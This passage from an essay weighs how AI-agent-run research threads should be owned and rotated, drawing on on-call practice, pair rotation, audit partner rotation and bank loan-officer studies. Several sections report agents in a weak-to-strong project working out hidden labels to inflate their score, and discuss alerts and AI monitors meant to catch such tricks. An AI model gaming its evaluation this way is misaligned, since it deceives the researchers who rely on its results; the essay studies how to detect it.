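Review does less for the other two aims. A reviewer can ask why the scoring rule looks odd but cannot change it, and an owner who expects to stay has no successor to prepare for. The simulations also assume that someone who reviews a file comes to know it. If reviewers only skim, the count of files at risk will fall even though no one has learned much.

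### When agents are the authors

The truck factor depends on a similar assumption, that people know the code they have changed. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that AI has made this assumption useless. People once had to write most code themselves, and usually had to understand some of it to do so. Now an agent can write a module and a person can accept it after studying it carefully, glancing at it or not reading it at all, and the project's history looks the same in each case.

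Wheeler also rejects the obvious fix of giving more weight to changes that people spent longer reviewing, or subtracting the lines that agents wrote. He thinks no such adjustment can work, because the history does not show whether the person understands the code.

Wheeler probably goes too far. A record can be consistent with any level of understanding and still indicate which level is likely. A researcher who has accepted or rejected 200 results on a thread will usually know it better than a colleague who has never opened it. Wheeler does not directly measure the link between authorship and understanding, and he presents his evidence from other studies as corroboration, not proof.

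Even so, the objection applies to much of the case for rotation. In the example, the truck factor rose from 2 to 3 because each new owner made 20 changes. It would have risen just as much if agents had proposed all 20 and the owners had accepted them without reading them.

Cury and Avelino tested how sensitive such figures are to AI-written code. They simulated AI having written some of the code in 10% to 50% of each developer's files in 24 popular projects. They based the AI's share of the code on how much developers had actually copied from ChatGPT, and subtracted it from the developers' scores. Most of these scenarios measurably changed the scores or the truck factor. But they assumed, without testing it, that people learn less from copied code, so the simulation cannot show how much understanding a team has lost. They also collected their data in late 2024, when developers were pasting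 snippets from a chat window. Agents now write whole projects, so the distortion is probably larger.

Review takes less effort than rotation, but the same problem weakens it as a substitute. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of how practitioners lose their understanding of software, one source describes how code review used to be "a conversation between developers" and has become a check on generated code. Another reports that teams now have more code than anyone has time to review in depth. Some teams put off understanding on purpose. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward."

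Short turns may therefore give more people a passing familiarity with a thread, but little more. If it takes a month or two to start understanding a software project, an owner with a three-month turn would spend much of it catching up. Agents may shorten this period because they can explain a thread far faster than a busy colleague could, but a fluent explanation can also leave the new owner thinking she understands more than she does.

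An organisation could check what people know instead of counting what they have touched. Wheeler's signs of real understanding include being able to predict how a system will behave on new inputs, find where a change has to go, tell essential behaviour from incidental behaviour, and reconstruct the reason for a puzzling decision.

All of these carry over to research threads. Near the end of a turn, a colleague could ask the owner to predict how the score will change if the agents remove one control or switch datasets. The agents could then run the experiment. Former owners could answer the same questions six months later, which would show how long their knowledge lasts.

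Wheeler predicts that systems with a good truck factor but poor results on tests of understanding will have trouble resolving incidents, and that the truck factor will not show this. He does not test the prediction, and nobody seems to have compared former owners of AI-run threads with colleagues who never owned them.

Partial knowledge still has some value. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that software development has never required one person to understand a whole system, only enough shared understanding for a team to change it safely. Three successive owners could reach that level together if one had studied the scoring rule, another the data and the third the failed ideas. If all three had only watched the dashboard, they would recognise the thread, but nobody in the organisation could explain its results.

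## The case for team ownership with a rotating duty

Several people can get to know a thread without taking turns owning it. Under team ownership, a few researchers own the thread together for as long as it runs, as in collective code ownership. They jointly decide what question to pursue and what counts as success, and they rarely change those decisions. Only the on-call duty rotates, every few days, so those not on call can do work that needs longer thought.

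Supporters of team ownership hope to keep the knowledge a long-term owner builds up without depending on one person. Researchers stay on the thread after their turn on duty ends, so the one who caught agents working out hidden labels in March is still there in June. Agents also run through nights, weekends and holidays, and no single owner can watch them the whole time.

The arrangement works only if a team can separate watching a thread from directing it. Operations teams, which keep websites and other computer services running, have long done something similar, and Google has described its version in detail.

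### A turn on call at Google

Google's site reliability engineers look after services such as Search and Gmail. Google's *Being On-Call* explains that many of their teams have two people on duty at once. The primary responds to urgent alerts. Depending on the team, the secondary either takes only the alerts that the primary misses or handles everything that isn't urgent.

Google's later chapter of advice, *On-Call*, describes the routine of a shift. The engineer starts by reading the handover from the previous shift. When monitoring software detects a serious fault, it sends an alert, usually to her phone. She usually has to start work on the problem within five minutes for a service that people are using, or 30 for a less urgent system. She first limits the harm to users, often by undoing the latest change, and then looks for the cause. If she gets stuck, she can call in the developers who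 built the service. After a significant incident, she writes a postmortem, which explains what happened and how to prevent it from happening again, without blaming individuals. At the end of the shift, she emails a handover to the next engineer.

Only one person at a time is primary. According to Google's *Dealing with Interrupts*, this spares the rest of the team and avoids the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that someone else will act. In the Google podcast interview *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson says that the engineer on call temporarily has authority equal to a vice president's. That engineer may not know the most about the problem, but is there and can decide. He advises against having two equal primaries, partly because colleagues would not know which one to ask.

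The engineer on call also does no project work. Google estimates that an engineer loses a couple of hours of productive work to a 20-minute interruption, because she has to switch to the new problem and then back. By that estimate, an owner whose agents interrupted her four times a day would get almost nothing else done. Giving all the interruptions to one person for a week lets everyone else concentrate, and this may be the best argument for rotating the duty on research threads too.

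These short turns depend on long preparation. Most of Google's reliability teams expect a new employee to need three to nine months to get ready for on-call duty. When a new team in California took over three services from a team in Washington State, its three more experienced members spent two months learning the services and then shadowed the old team's shifts. A month later they took over primary on-call duty, with the old team as backup. A research team that rotates its duty every week would still need members who had known the thread for much longer than a week.

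### How many people a rotation needs

Google wants its reliability engineers to spend at least half their time on engineering projects. Of the rest, at most half can go on being on call, which is 25% of their total time. This limit determines the smallest workable team:

share of time on call = people on duty ÷ people in the rotation

If a primary and a secondary are always on duty, each person is on call half the time in a team of four and a third of the time in a team of six. In a team of eight, each person is on call a quarter of the time, or one week in four if shifts last a week.

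Google's minimum for a service shared by two distant sites is six people at each. Google does not show the arithmetic, but the figure works if each site covers 12 hours a day, so that nobody has to work nights. Two of the six at each site would be on duty in any week, so each person would be on call for a sixth of all hours.

Google also sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. Its engineers have found that an incident takes six hours on average, counting the search for the cause, the repair, the postmortem and the bug fixes that follow, so two fill the shift. Most shifts should have none, because a team that deals with the same fault every day has little time left when something else breaks. In a hypothetical example from Google, a team gets five incidents per shift, which is 30 hours of work in 12, so the engineers patch each problem and never get to the cause.

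Too few incidents also cause problems. Engineers who are rarely on call, or whose system almost never fails, lose touch with how the system works. They become overconfident or underconfident, and discover what they have forgotten only when something breaks. Google therefore wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter. A 13-week quarter has 26 week-long shifts, 13 primary and 13 secondary, so a single-site rotation can have at most 26 members if each serves once, or 13 if each serves twice.

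To keep skills fresh, teams run an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. One engineer describes a fault, often based on a real one, and a volunteer explains which screens she would open and what she would try, while colleagues listen and help. Research teams could easily copy this. The leader could announce that a thread's score had jumped overnight from 0.5 to 0.9, then answer questions using the logs of a real case in which agents had cheated.

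The staffing rules are harder to copy. Few organisations would assign eight researchers to one thread. Four would be enough without a secondary, but then nobody would cover for the person on duty when she was ill or asleep. Organisations would more likely share one rotation across several threads, which weakens the case for a rotating duty because the person on duty would often be watching a thread she had no part in directing.

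A research team may not need anyone awake at night, though. A website with a 99.99% availability target can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. If the nine agents in the weak-to-strong project had stalled for eight hours, the project would have lost 72 agent-hours, or roughly $1,600 at its average cost per agent-hour. Most managers would accept that loss rather than wake a researcher. Night cover makes more sense when agents could do damage outside their own workspaces, or when a stopped experiment leaves very expensive hardware idle.

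### The training of OPT-175B

Meta had the second problem when it trained OPT-175B, a large language model built as a more open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. A single training run occupied 992 specialised processors for about two months, and Meta later released a 114-page logbook of the run. *OPT-175B*, a reference page about the model, describes the logbook as a record of the on-call engineers who kept the training going. The page dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, although Susan Zhang, one of the project's researchers, has given the length as 56. By either figure, the run made progress for only a little over half of the time.

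Most of the interruptions came from broken hardware. *OPT* (2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of service, and estimates that the system restarted itself at least 70 more times. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones, and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

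This is ordinary on-call work, but the run also failed in a way that took more judgement to fix. Sometimes the loss, a measure of the model's errors, rose instead of falling. The engineers could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. They learned to choose a checkpoint at which certain internal numbers still looked healthy. They also tried a different training algorithm, but training soon stalled, so they switched back.

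The next engineer on duty had to know what her colleagues had tried and why. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the engineers recorded the intent behind each experiment as well as its numbers, so that later decisions had context. A useful handover note might have read like this invented example: "Loss diverged at 03:10. Restarted from the 23:00 checkpoint, where the numbers still looked healthy, with the learning rate cut by a third. Two machines out for testing. If it diverges again, go further back before cutting the rate again." The next engineer could not have worked out the advice in the last sentence from the settings.

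The logbook shows that a team can keep one long run going by taking turns, but also that it is hard to separate watching the run from directing it. Replacing a broken machine doesn't alter the experiment, but lowering the learning rate does. Zhang and colleagues report that changes to the learning rate clearly affected how well the model predicted text it had not trained on, so an engineer who made one overnight was helping to decide how the model turned out.

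Software has since taken over much of the routine work. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on about 16,000 processors, had 419 failures in 54 days, and automation handled 99% of the recoveries. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk for people who run large training jobs, covers automatic restarts as a standard topic. The decisions left to people are increasingly those that affect the experiment itself.

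### Claude as first responder

Anthropic has automated other parts of the duty besides restarts. Its continuous integration system builds and tests every change engineers make to the company's code. By 2026, Claude was the first responder when that system failed, as Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes.

Claude reads alerts as they come in and uses written rules to decide whether to call the engineer on duty or wait until morning. Once an incident is open, one Claude agent sends others to search the logs, measurements, recent code changes and colleagues' messages, then combines their findings into a report. The median time to the first analysis is 14 minutes, and in the fastest cases Claude names the cause within four minutes. Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one.

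Claude also keeps a file of lessons from past incidents and reads it before each new investigation. The engineer who built the system once guessed at a cause from a settings file before checking the measurements, so one entry is "query the data first, then theorize." When a pattern recurs often enough, the team adds it to the agents' standing instructions. Every Monday, Claude writes a handover report so one engineer can take over from another.

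People still do the parts that require a decision. The engineer on call can redirect the investigation or suggest another explanation, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is sometimes wrong at first. Claude most often proposes a fix as a code change, which the engineer reviews, accepts and deploys. Every code change has a named human owner, even though the duty rotates. But another agent, working with one engineer's permissions, can already release some changes gradually and roll them back if it detects a problem.

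The article also promotes the product it describes, and Anthropic does not give response times from before Claude took over, so it is hard to tell how much faster the team has become. Still, 14 minutes is quick for a first analysis that draws on half a dozen sources, and the engineer no longer has to start each incident with an hour at a laptop.

A research team could use the same arrangement, with one agent watching the agents that run the experiments. The duty would then take so little time that four people could cover many threads. But it would also create the quiet shifts that worry Google. The engineer who set up the system worked through an incident with Claude, step by step, to write a 617-line guide to investigating a difficult type of bug. His successors can have Claude follow the guide without doing such an investigation themselves. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation again,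 because the incidents that reach them will be the ones Claude could not solve.

### Changing one member of a pair

People will not learn much about a thread from a duty that takes an hour a week. Some software teams have instead rotated the work itself, by having people program in pairs and changing one member of each pair at a time.

In *Sustainable Software Development through Overlapping Pair Rotation*, Sedano, Ralph and Péraire (2016) studied how projects at Pivotal, a software company, could succeed even though people kept joining and leaving. They worked alongside several project teams, interviewed 21 engineers, designers and product managers, and developed a theory of how the teams coped.

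In overlapping pair rotation, one person stays with a piece of work while the other moves on. Dana and Eli might work on it on Monday, Eli and Farah on Tuesday, and Farah and Dana on Wednesday. One member of each pair worked on it the day before, so the team doesn't have to write everything down. Traffic Parrot's *How pair-programming brings down knowledge silos* (2022) quotes Sedano and colleagues, who doubted that documentation alone was enough. Agents make the written record more complete, but a partner can still answer questions that the record doesn't cover.

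The Pivotal teams supported the rotation with other practices, which *Theory of Sustainable Software Development through Team Code Ownership* (2016), a summary of the work, lists. Everyone keeps the same working hours, any engineer may change any part of the code, and the team continually tidies it. Automated tests show a newcomer when she has broken something. A research thread would need an equivalent of these tests, such as a set of controls and transfer tests that the agents run after every major change.

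Sedano and colleagues describe teams that managed well, but they had no comparison group and did not measure how much the rotation contributed. They warn that the results may not apply to companies with a different culture. People on Pivotal's teams also changed partners every day and did the work by hand, so each new partner learned by doing it.

Belshee's *Promiscuous Pairing and Beginner's Mind* gives numbers from a single team at a startup called Silver Platter Software. The team tried changing pairs at intervals from one hour to three days, using an egg timer to enforce the shorter ones. It also compared two ways of changing pairs. In one, the same person stayed with a task until it was finished. In the other, whoever had been on the task longest left, so each person joined as a beginner, stayed to teach the next arrival, and then moved to something else.

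The team worked fastest when it changed pairs every 90 minutes and the person who had been on the task longest left. When it switched more often than about once an hour, it did better to keep one person on the task, because a newcomer had not yet learned enough to teach anyone. Pairs that stayed together for half a day or a full day did badly, and the longest pairings reached only slightly more than half the top speed. When the team grew from six people to 11, the best interval rose to two hours. Belshee suspected that people needed longer to catch up because they had been away from each part of the code for longer.

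The same team also compared tasks owned by one person with tasks owned by everyone. Every version of team ownership was faster than every version of individual ownership. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was about 70%, with a measurement error of about 10%.

These are striking results, but they come from the person who promoted the method, and the team tried each option for only a week or two. The team measured speed by how much work each pair finished, using its own estimates of task size. If it enjoyed a new arrangement, it could easily have estimated generously. The team was also growing and learning its system throughout, which may explain some of the gain. *Ten Years of Pair Programming* reports that another team has used the practice for five years and now prefers to change every 180 minutes, so the best interval may depend heavily on the team.

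Very short turns worked better for Belshee's programmers when someone who knew the task stayed on it. A research team could similarly have two people review each thread's results together and replace the longer-serving one every few weeks. This would take twice as much of the researchers' time, but both reviewers would have to look at the results closely enough to discuss them. This evidence doesn't justify handing over a research thread every 90 minutes, because Belshee's programmers moved between short tasks in a system they all worked on every day, while a thread's owner has to learn why months of experiments turned out as they did.

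### Faults that set off no alarm

On-call duty works well when failures trigger alerts. Google's rule is that every urgent alert should require a person to act at once. But a research thread can go badly wrong without triggering an alert. For example, when an agent works out the hidden labels, its score rises and the dashboard shows an improvement.

Operations teams have silent faults too. Google tells its engineers to assume that every system contains bugs that have not yet caused an alert. Anthropic's account of Claude opens with such a fault. An engineer learned one night that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Tests that don't run can't fail, so he heard about the problem from a colleague rather than an alert. Claude soon traced it to a setting that someone had switched on that morning, but only after a person had noticed that something was missing.

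A team could write alerts for research, such as one that fires when a score jumps overnight and another that fires when an agent submits a long series of answers that differ by a single prediction. The second alert would have caught the label trick in the weak-to-strong project, but nobody on that project had foreseen the agents' tricks. Alerts and files of past lessons are good at catching tricks that people have already seen.

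Research also differs from running a website in what counts as a repair. If a website fails and recovers after a restart, users are better off even if no one knows why. Google still discourages its engineers from dismissing an alert as a passing glitch, because the fault will probably return on a colleague's shift. But if the person on duty restarts an experiment until a disappointing result improves, she biases the research, because the disappointing result may have been correct.

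Short turns also make slow problems harder to see. Google warns that on large teams, each person on duty can endure a week of the same irritating faults and then hand them on without investigating the cause. Gradual drift that a long-term owner might notice could also be missed, because each duty holder would know of only one small change. Google's teams hold regular reviews to look for patterns across shifts, and a research team would need them even more.

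The team should also limit what the person on duty can decide alone. She could stop the agents, replace failed equipment, and set aside a suspicious result. The whole team would decide whether to change the scoring rule, drop a control, or accept a result as established. The OPT-175B run suggests that some decisions won't clearly belong to either group, so the handover note should record any change that could affect the result and the reason for it. One member might still need the final say when the team disagrees. Sharing a thread can also make it unclear who takes the blame for a wrong result.

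The person on duty would have to look for faults that trigger no alert. She might choose a few recent successes each week and try to make them fail, by changing the dataset or removing the step that supposedly explains the gain. But she could do this well only if she knew the thread about as well as an owner. That favours a team of three or four people who follow it closely, but a team that small cannot keep a primary and a secondary on duty without exceeding Google's 25% limit.

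## Does a new owner catch what the old one missed?

Supporters of rotation expect a new owner to find faults that trigger no alert. She could notice an error that the previous owner had stopped seeing, or be more willing to end a failing thread because she didn't start it. Knowing that a successor will take over could also make the current owner more honest.

These call for different arrangements, so it matters which one happens. A reader can notice an error without owning the thread, but ending the thread takes someone with authority over it. If owners expect somebody to check their work, they may report honestly without a change of owner.

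### New audit partners and old errors

Auditing offers the most evidence on whether a new owner notices what the old one missed. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are right, and one senior member of the audit firm, the engagement partner, leads the work. The American accounting profession began requiring firms to change partners in the 1970s. Since 2003, US regulators have required partners to leave a client after five years in a row and stay away for another five. The audit firm keeps the client and its files, much as an AI company would keep the agents and their logs.

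The most favourable results come from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that audits were better in the years immediately before and after a mandatory change of partner. They used records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. These records show errors that auditors caught, whereas most studies have to infer audit quality from the published accounts.

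A new partner's fresh eyes cannot explain an improvement that came before the change. The departing partner more likely took extra care because a colleague would soon go through the files.

The benefit also seems to depend on how strong the other checks are. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies and found better audits in the three years after a partner rotation. The gain was largest in provinces with weak legal development and many competing audit firms. Where legal institutions were stronger, or a few large firms dominated the market, rotation did not improve audits.

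American studies are less encouraging, and interpreting them requires distinguishing between making an error and finding one. If a company overstates its profits in 2009 and an audit partner who takes over in 2011 discovers it that year, researchers count a misstatement in 2009 and a discovery in 2011.

Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, identified audit partners from the names copied on letters between companies and the US securities regulator. Companies with a new partner had misstatements about as often as companies that had kept theirs, but they discovered and announced more errors in earlier accounts. They also made larger allowances for tax benefits they might never be able to use, which suggests that new partners were questioning old estimates.

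The new partners apparently found their predecessors' errors but made no fewer themselves. Similarly, a new owner who takes over a thread in April might discover that a January result relied on leaked labels, yet produce results in May that are no more reliable than the previous owner's.

The largest study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found even less. Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audits. Their sample covered 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. They compared how long a partner had served with six measures of audit quality, including faults found by the board's inspectors and by the audit firms' own reviews.

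Five of the six measures showed no clear relation to how long the partner had served. The exception was announcements of corrected accounts, which were more frequent in the first two years after a change, as Laurion and colleagues had also found. The board inspected only about a tenth of the audits in the sample, so it could have missed a small effect. Gipper and colleagues also examined the firms' own reviews. When they counted only major faults, the number rose slightly as partners stayed longer, but the result was weak and they put little trust in it. The journal version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, also finds little support for fresh-look benefits.

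Another American study, *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, also found no improvement. It found limited evidence that accounts were more likely to contain a serious error after a change of partner, particularly when the audit firm was also fairly new to the client, so neither partner nor firm knew the company well.

Audit firms prepare for a change of partner in ways that may hide some of its effect. New partners spend more hours on a client in their first year, and Gipper and colleagues think this extra work makes up for what the partners don't yet know. For large clients, the next partner often shadows the current one before taking over. This probably makes the handover smoother, but the new partner may also pick up the old one's assumptions before she can question them. An overlap between thread owners could have the same drawback.

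Larger staff changes seem to uncover more errors. When a new lead partner arrived together with a new reviewing partner or senior manager, companies were more likely to announce corrections to past accounts. The PCAOB's *Data Points* reports that between 2005 and 2024, an average of 29% of companies that made major corrections had changed audit firms in the year before, compared with 11% of companies generally.

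But companies with problems may also be more likely to change auditors. Gipper and colleagues similarly found that partners who left early without an obvious reason, such as retirement or promotion, were more likely to have had a client with faulty accounts or a bad inspection. An organisation that replaces the owners of troubled threads and then finds many errors will therefore learn little about whether new owners are better at catching them. Changing owners on a fixed schedule is a fairer test.

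American audits are also subject to inspections, lawsuits and investor scrutiny, so a new partner may have few serious errors left to find. Most AI-run threads have no outside inspector, which makes them more like the Chinese companies that benefited from rotation. Unlike an auditor, a new owner can also repeat the events under review, by rerunning an experiment. A new owner could therefore find more errors in research than a new partner finds in American accounts, but the audit studies do not test this.

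### Stopping work that someone else began

An owner can notice that a thread is failing and still keep it going. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, the tendency of people to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. An owner who picked the scoring rule and has defended it for three months has a reason to ask for one more run.

In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput looked for this tendency in Californian banks. They found that after senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans, as one would expect if the previous managers had been reluctant to admit that their loans had failed.

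More write-offs after a change of manager do not prove that the new managers judged the loans more accurately. The managers didn't leave on a schedule, and a bank may replace its managers because its loans are going bad. A new manager also has a selfish reason to write off doubtful loans at once, since the predecessor takes the blame and later results look better by comparison.

Experiments can rule out the first of these problems, because the researchers decide who faces the failing project. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave managers a simulated product launch that went badly and asked whether they would withdraw the product. Many managers stayed committed to it, and giving them better information did not solve this. Bringing in a new decision maker helped more, as did committing the managers in advance to a fixed stopping rule.

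A stopping rule is a serious alternative to rotation because it takes almost no effort and leaves the owner in place. Before a thread starts, its owner could agree to end it if the best method fails on two new datasets. But such rules suit threads with a clear measure of success. In exploratory work, an unexpected failure is sometimes the most interesting result, and a stopping rule could end the thread just as it becomes worthwhile.

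Rotation has a similar risk, since a newcomer may stop good work. After the disappointing production trial in the weak-to-strong project, for example, a new owner could reasonably have closed the thread. The researchers suspected that they had set the trial up poorly, which was a reason to try again, but an outsider could have mistaken this for an excuse from an owner unwilling to give up the project.

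A new owner may also prefer to start her own project, because she will get more credit for a new idea than for finishing a colleague's. If she stops a good thread to do so, the mistake is hard to detect, because nobody learns what the thread would have found. Continuing a bad thread is easier to detect, since everyone can see the failures accumulate.

Suppose 20 threads change hands and five are dead ends. The old owners would have stopped two dead ends and none of the good threads. The new owners stop four dead ends but also three good threads. They corrected two errors and made three new ones, so changing owners is worthwhile only if continuing a dead end does more harm than losing a good thread.

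Dead ends are less expensive when agents are cheap, at least if experiments need little computing power. At the weak-to-strong project's costs, a laboratory could afford a few wasted weeks. A false result could do far more damage if other threads build on it. New owners may therefore be more useful for rejecting doubtful results than for deciding which threads to end.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

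The best test of honest reporting comes from a large international bank in Argentina. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied loan officers who each managed several business borrowers. An officer recommended how much to lend to a company and rated the loan's risk from 1 (safest) to 5, so a bad rating could make the officer's own earlier decision look poor.

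This combination resembles the position of a thread owner, who chooses the direction of the research and then judges its results. An auditor's position is different because she does not run the company whose accounts she checks.

The bank recommended that an officer manage a borrowing company for no more than three years. Companies had started with their officers at different times, so the three-year limits fell on different dates, unrelated to how well the companies were doing. This gave the researchers a natural experiment, in which ordinary events change one factor almost as cleanly as an experimenter would. They could watch how the same officer rated the same company as the limit approached.

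They also needed to know whether a rating had changed because the officer had become more honest or because the company had become riskier. Most borrowers had loans from several banks, and Argentina's central bank kept a public register of each bank's ratings, so the researchers compared each rating with other banks' ratings of the same company. Their records covered 1,248 companies and 100 loan officers.

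During the first two years with a company, officers' ratings became more optimistic and worse at predicting default. In the third year, the optimism disappeared and the ratings became informative again. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after accounting for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, the difference was 28 percentage points.

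The same change appeared when the officer passed the three-year mark and kept the company. No successor had arrived in these cases, so the change must have come from expecting one. The bank also had a computer program that rated borrowers from their accounts and payment history. Its ratings showed no such pattern in the third year, so the borrowers probably had not changed.

Officers had good reason to hide bad news. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies. But if a successor exposed the problem, the first officer's career suffered two to four times as much. A successor who reported bad news in the first six months suffered no penalty.

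Hertzberg and colleagues explain these choices with a model in which the bank tries to judge which officers are skilled. A simplified version shows how the prospect of a successor can make honesty the better choice. In it, half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans are sound 70% of the time and an unskilled officer's 30%. When a loan is bad, a skilled officer spots the trouble 65% of the time and an unskilled one 35%. The bank assumes that an officer who reports no trouble has seen none.

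An officer now spots a bad loan. The bank's estimate of the chance that she is skilled depends on what happens next:

| What happens | Estimated chance that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports the bad loan | 44% |
| She keeps quiet and has no successor | 52% |
| She keeps quiet and a successor finds the problem | 19% |
| She keeps quiet and a successor finds nothing | 59% |

Reporting the loan lowers her reputation from 50% to 44%, because she made a bad loan but at least spotted it. With no successor, she does better to keep quiet. If a successor will have an even chance of finding the problem, keeping quiet leaves her reputation at 39% on average, so she does better to report the loan.

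The successor has to be fairly likely to find the fault. With these numbers, if that chance drops much below 40%, the previous owner is again better off keeping quiet. A successor who only skims a thread's record would therefore do little to keep them honest.

Young officers and those who had made many of the loans themselves had the most to lose. The oldest quarter of officers did not change how they reported when they faced rotation, presumably because their reputations were already settled. If this holds for researchers, a rotation schedule would affect junior owners more than well-known ones, whose results colleagues may be slower to question.

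Incoming officers do not seem to have invented bad news to make themselves look good, since their ratings predicted default about as well as outgoing officers' ratings did. The version published in 2010 also reports that the bank's lending became more sensitive to officers' reports, so the more honest ratings affected lending decisions.

But the three-year rule did little to make officers more honest in the second year. On a research thread, colleagues might build on an inflated result for months before the owner had a reason to correct it. The officers responded because they expected to be checked, so an organisation might do better to keep the owner and have a colleague rerun some results on dates the owner can't predict. The bank study doesn't test surprise checks, but its results are a reason to try them before rotating owners.

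### When the successor cannot check

Honesty improved in Argentina partly because a successor could find evidence of hidden trouble. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studies a bank in India where successors had much less evidence. The bank lent to farmers who kept no financial records, so loan officers judged for themselves who was honest and who had relatives to help in a bad year. Each crop loan was repaid in a single payment after 12 months, and loan officers moved to another branch after about three years.

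A loan made near the end of an officer's turn therefore came due under another officer. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected turn were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans. The increase was 18% for loans made in the last three months and 22% for those made in the last month.

Loans that were due to pass to a successor did worse even when the original officer happened to stay, so the successor's inexperience cannot explain the difference. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that officers had chosen borrowers less carefully because they expected someone else to deal with the results. Successors may also have made less effort, since managers couldn't tell whether a bad loan came from careless lending or careless collection.

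Near the end of their turns, the same officers were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before. A past default was in the bank's files, where the successor could easily find it.

Judging by the two banks, an owner whose turn is about to end will probably tidy up the parts of a thread that her successor can check and neglect the rest. Agents' logs should make their experiments easy to check, and a successor can rerun the most important ones. It is harder to check whether the owner chose the data carefully or gave a dull idea a fair chance, so a manager should worry about those decisions in the owner's last weeks.

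An organisation could reduce the problem by ending each turn with a rerun of the latest results on data that the departing owner did not choose. It could also leave major decisions about direction to the incoming owner, who will have to carry them out.

### A fresh AI reader

If a thread mainly needs someone new to read its record, that reader might not have to be a person. Anthropic tested something close to this in its study of 129 research detours. Its best model of April 2026 chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time.

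The cases came from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. The models were given only the record up to the researcher's wrong turn and had no stake in the work so far, so in that respect they were like a new owner reading the logs.

But a sample of wrong turns gives any other reader an advantage, much as a weaker chess player can often improve on a stronger player's blunders. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, to check whether the judge, another Claude model, just preferred the models' suggestions. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in those cases.

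The two results allow a rough calculation. If detours make up a share *d* of all decisions, a model with these success rates would beat the researcher in a share of cases equal to:

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

This reaches one half only when *d* is about 68%, so a laboratory would have to take a wrong turn at more than two in three decisions before it should replace its researchers' choices with the model's. The figure is only a guide, because the real sessions also contained ordinary moments that fit neither group, but few laboratories can take wrong turns that often.

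A fresh AI reader looks more useful as a source of second opinions, but the owner must judge its suggestions without knowing whether she is on a detour. Following every suggestion will make her drop good ideas along with bad ones, as a newcomer might, but if she follows only those she already finds convincing, the reader may not change her mind when it matters most.

Another weakness of the test is that the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had carried out the models' suggestions. A suggestion can seem good and still fail for a reason that appears only when someone tries it. Laboratories could fix this fairly easily by having agents run both next steps and comparing the results.

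Anthropic has also tried fresh reading on code, using an automated Claude reviewer that now checks every proposed change to its codebase. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed those bugs. The published figure doesn't include how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. People probably wrote much of the older code, whereas a model that reviews work by copies of itself may share their blind spots.

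An AI reader has one advantage over a person because it can start each session with no memory of the thread, whereas a person is new to it only once. In *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, a study of Chinese auditors, partners who returned to a client after two years away tended to treat that client more favourably, so the break had not made them outsiders again. An organisation could use a new AI session every week and still have a reader with no history on the thread.

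The case is weaker for the other benefits of a new owner. An AI reader can recommend ending a thread, but the owner who is attached to it still decides, unless the organisation sends the recommendation to someone else. The reader might encourage honest reporting if owners expect it to find hidden problems and know that a manager will see its report. But at the Argentine bank, officers' ratings still became too optimistic even though every borrower also had an automatic rating. The bank's rating program could use only accounts, payment records and collateral. A modern model can read a thread's entire log and rerun its experiments, but it cannot see what an owner knows and never writes down.

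### A randomised comparison of threads

A laboratory with many AI-run threads could test all of this directly. It could take threads that have had the same owner for three months and randomly assign each to one of four arrangements:

- The owner stays.
- A new owner takes over.
- The owner stays, and a colleague reads the record and reports to a manager.
- The owner stays, and a fresh AI session does the reading and reporting.

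Owners who keep their threads and have no reader should get extra time to re-examine their own work. New audit partners put in more hours, and without that extra time for the owners who stay, the effect of a new owner's added effort could be mistaken for the effect of a fresh perspective.

To measure how well people or models notice faults, the organisers could plant some in the record, such as a leaked label or a missing control, and count how many are found within two weeks. They would have to remove any unfound faults before anyone relied on the results. They should also count false alarms, because a reader who objects to everything will find every planted fault.

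Decisions to stop a thread need a different measure. Whenever someone ended a thread, agents could continue it on a fixed budget, and judges who didn't know which group it came from could decide whether it had produced anything worthwhile. This would show how often each group stopped good work. Researchers can rarely do this with human projects because a cancelled project loses its staff, but agents can continue from the saved files.

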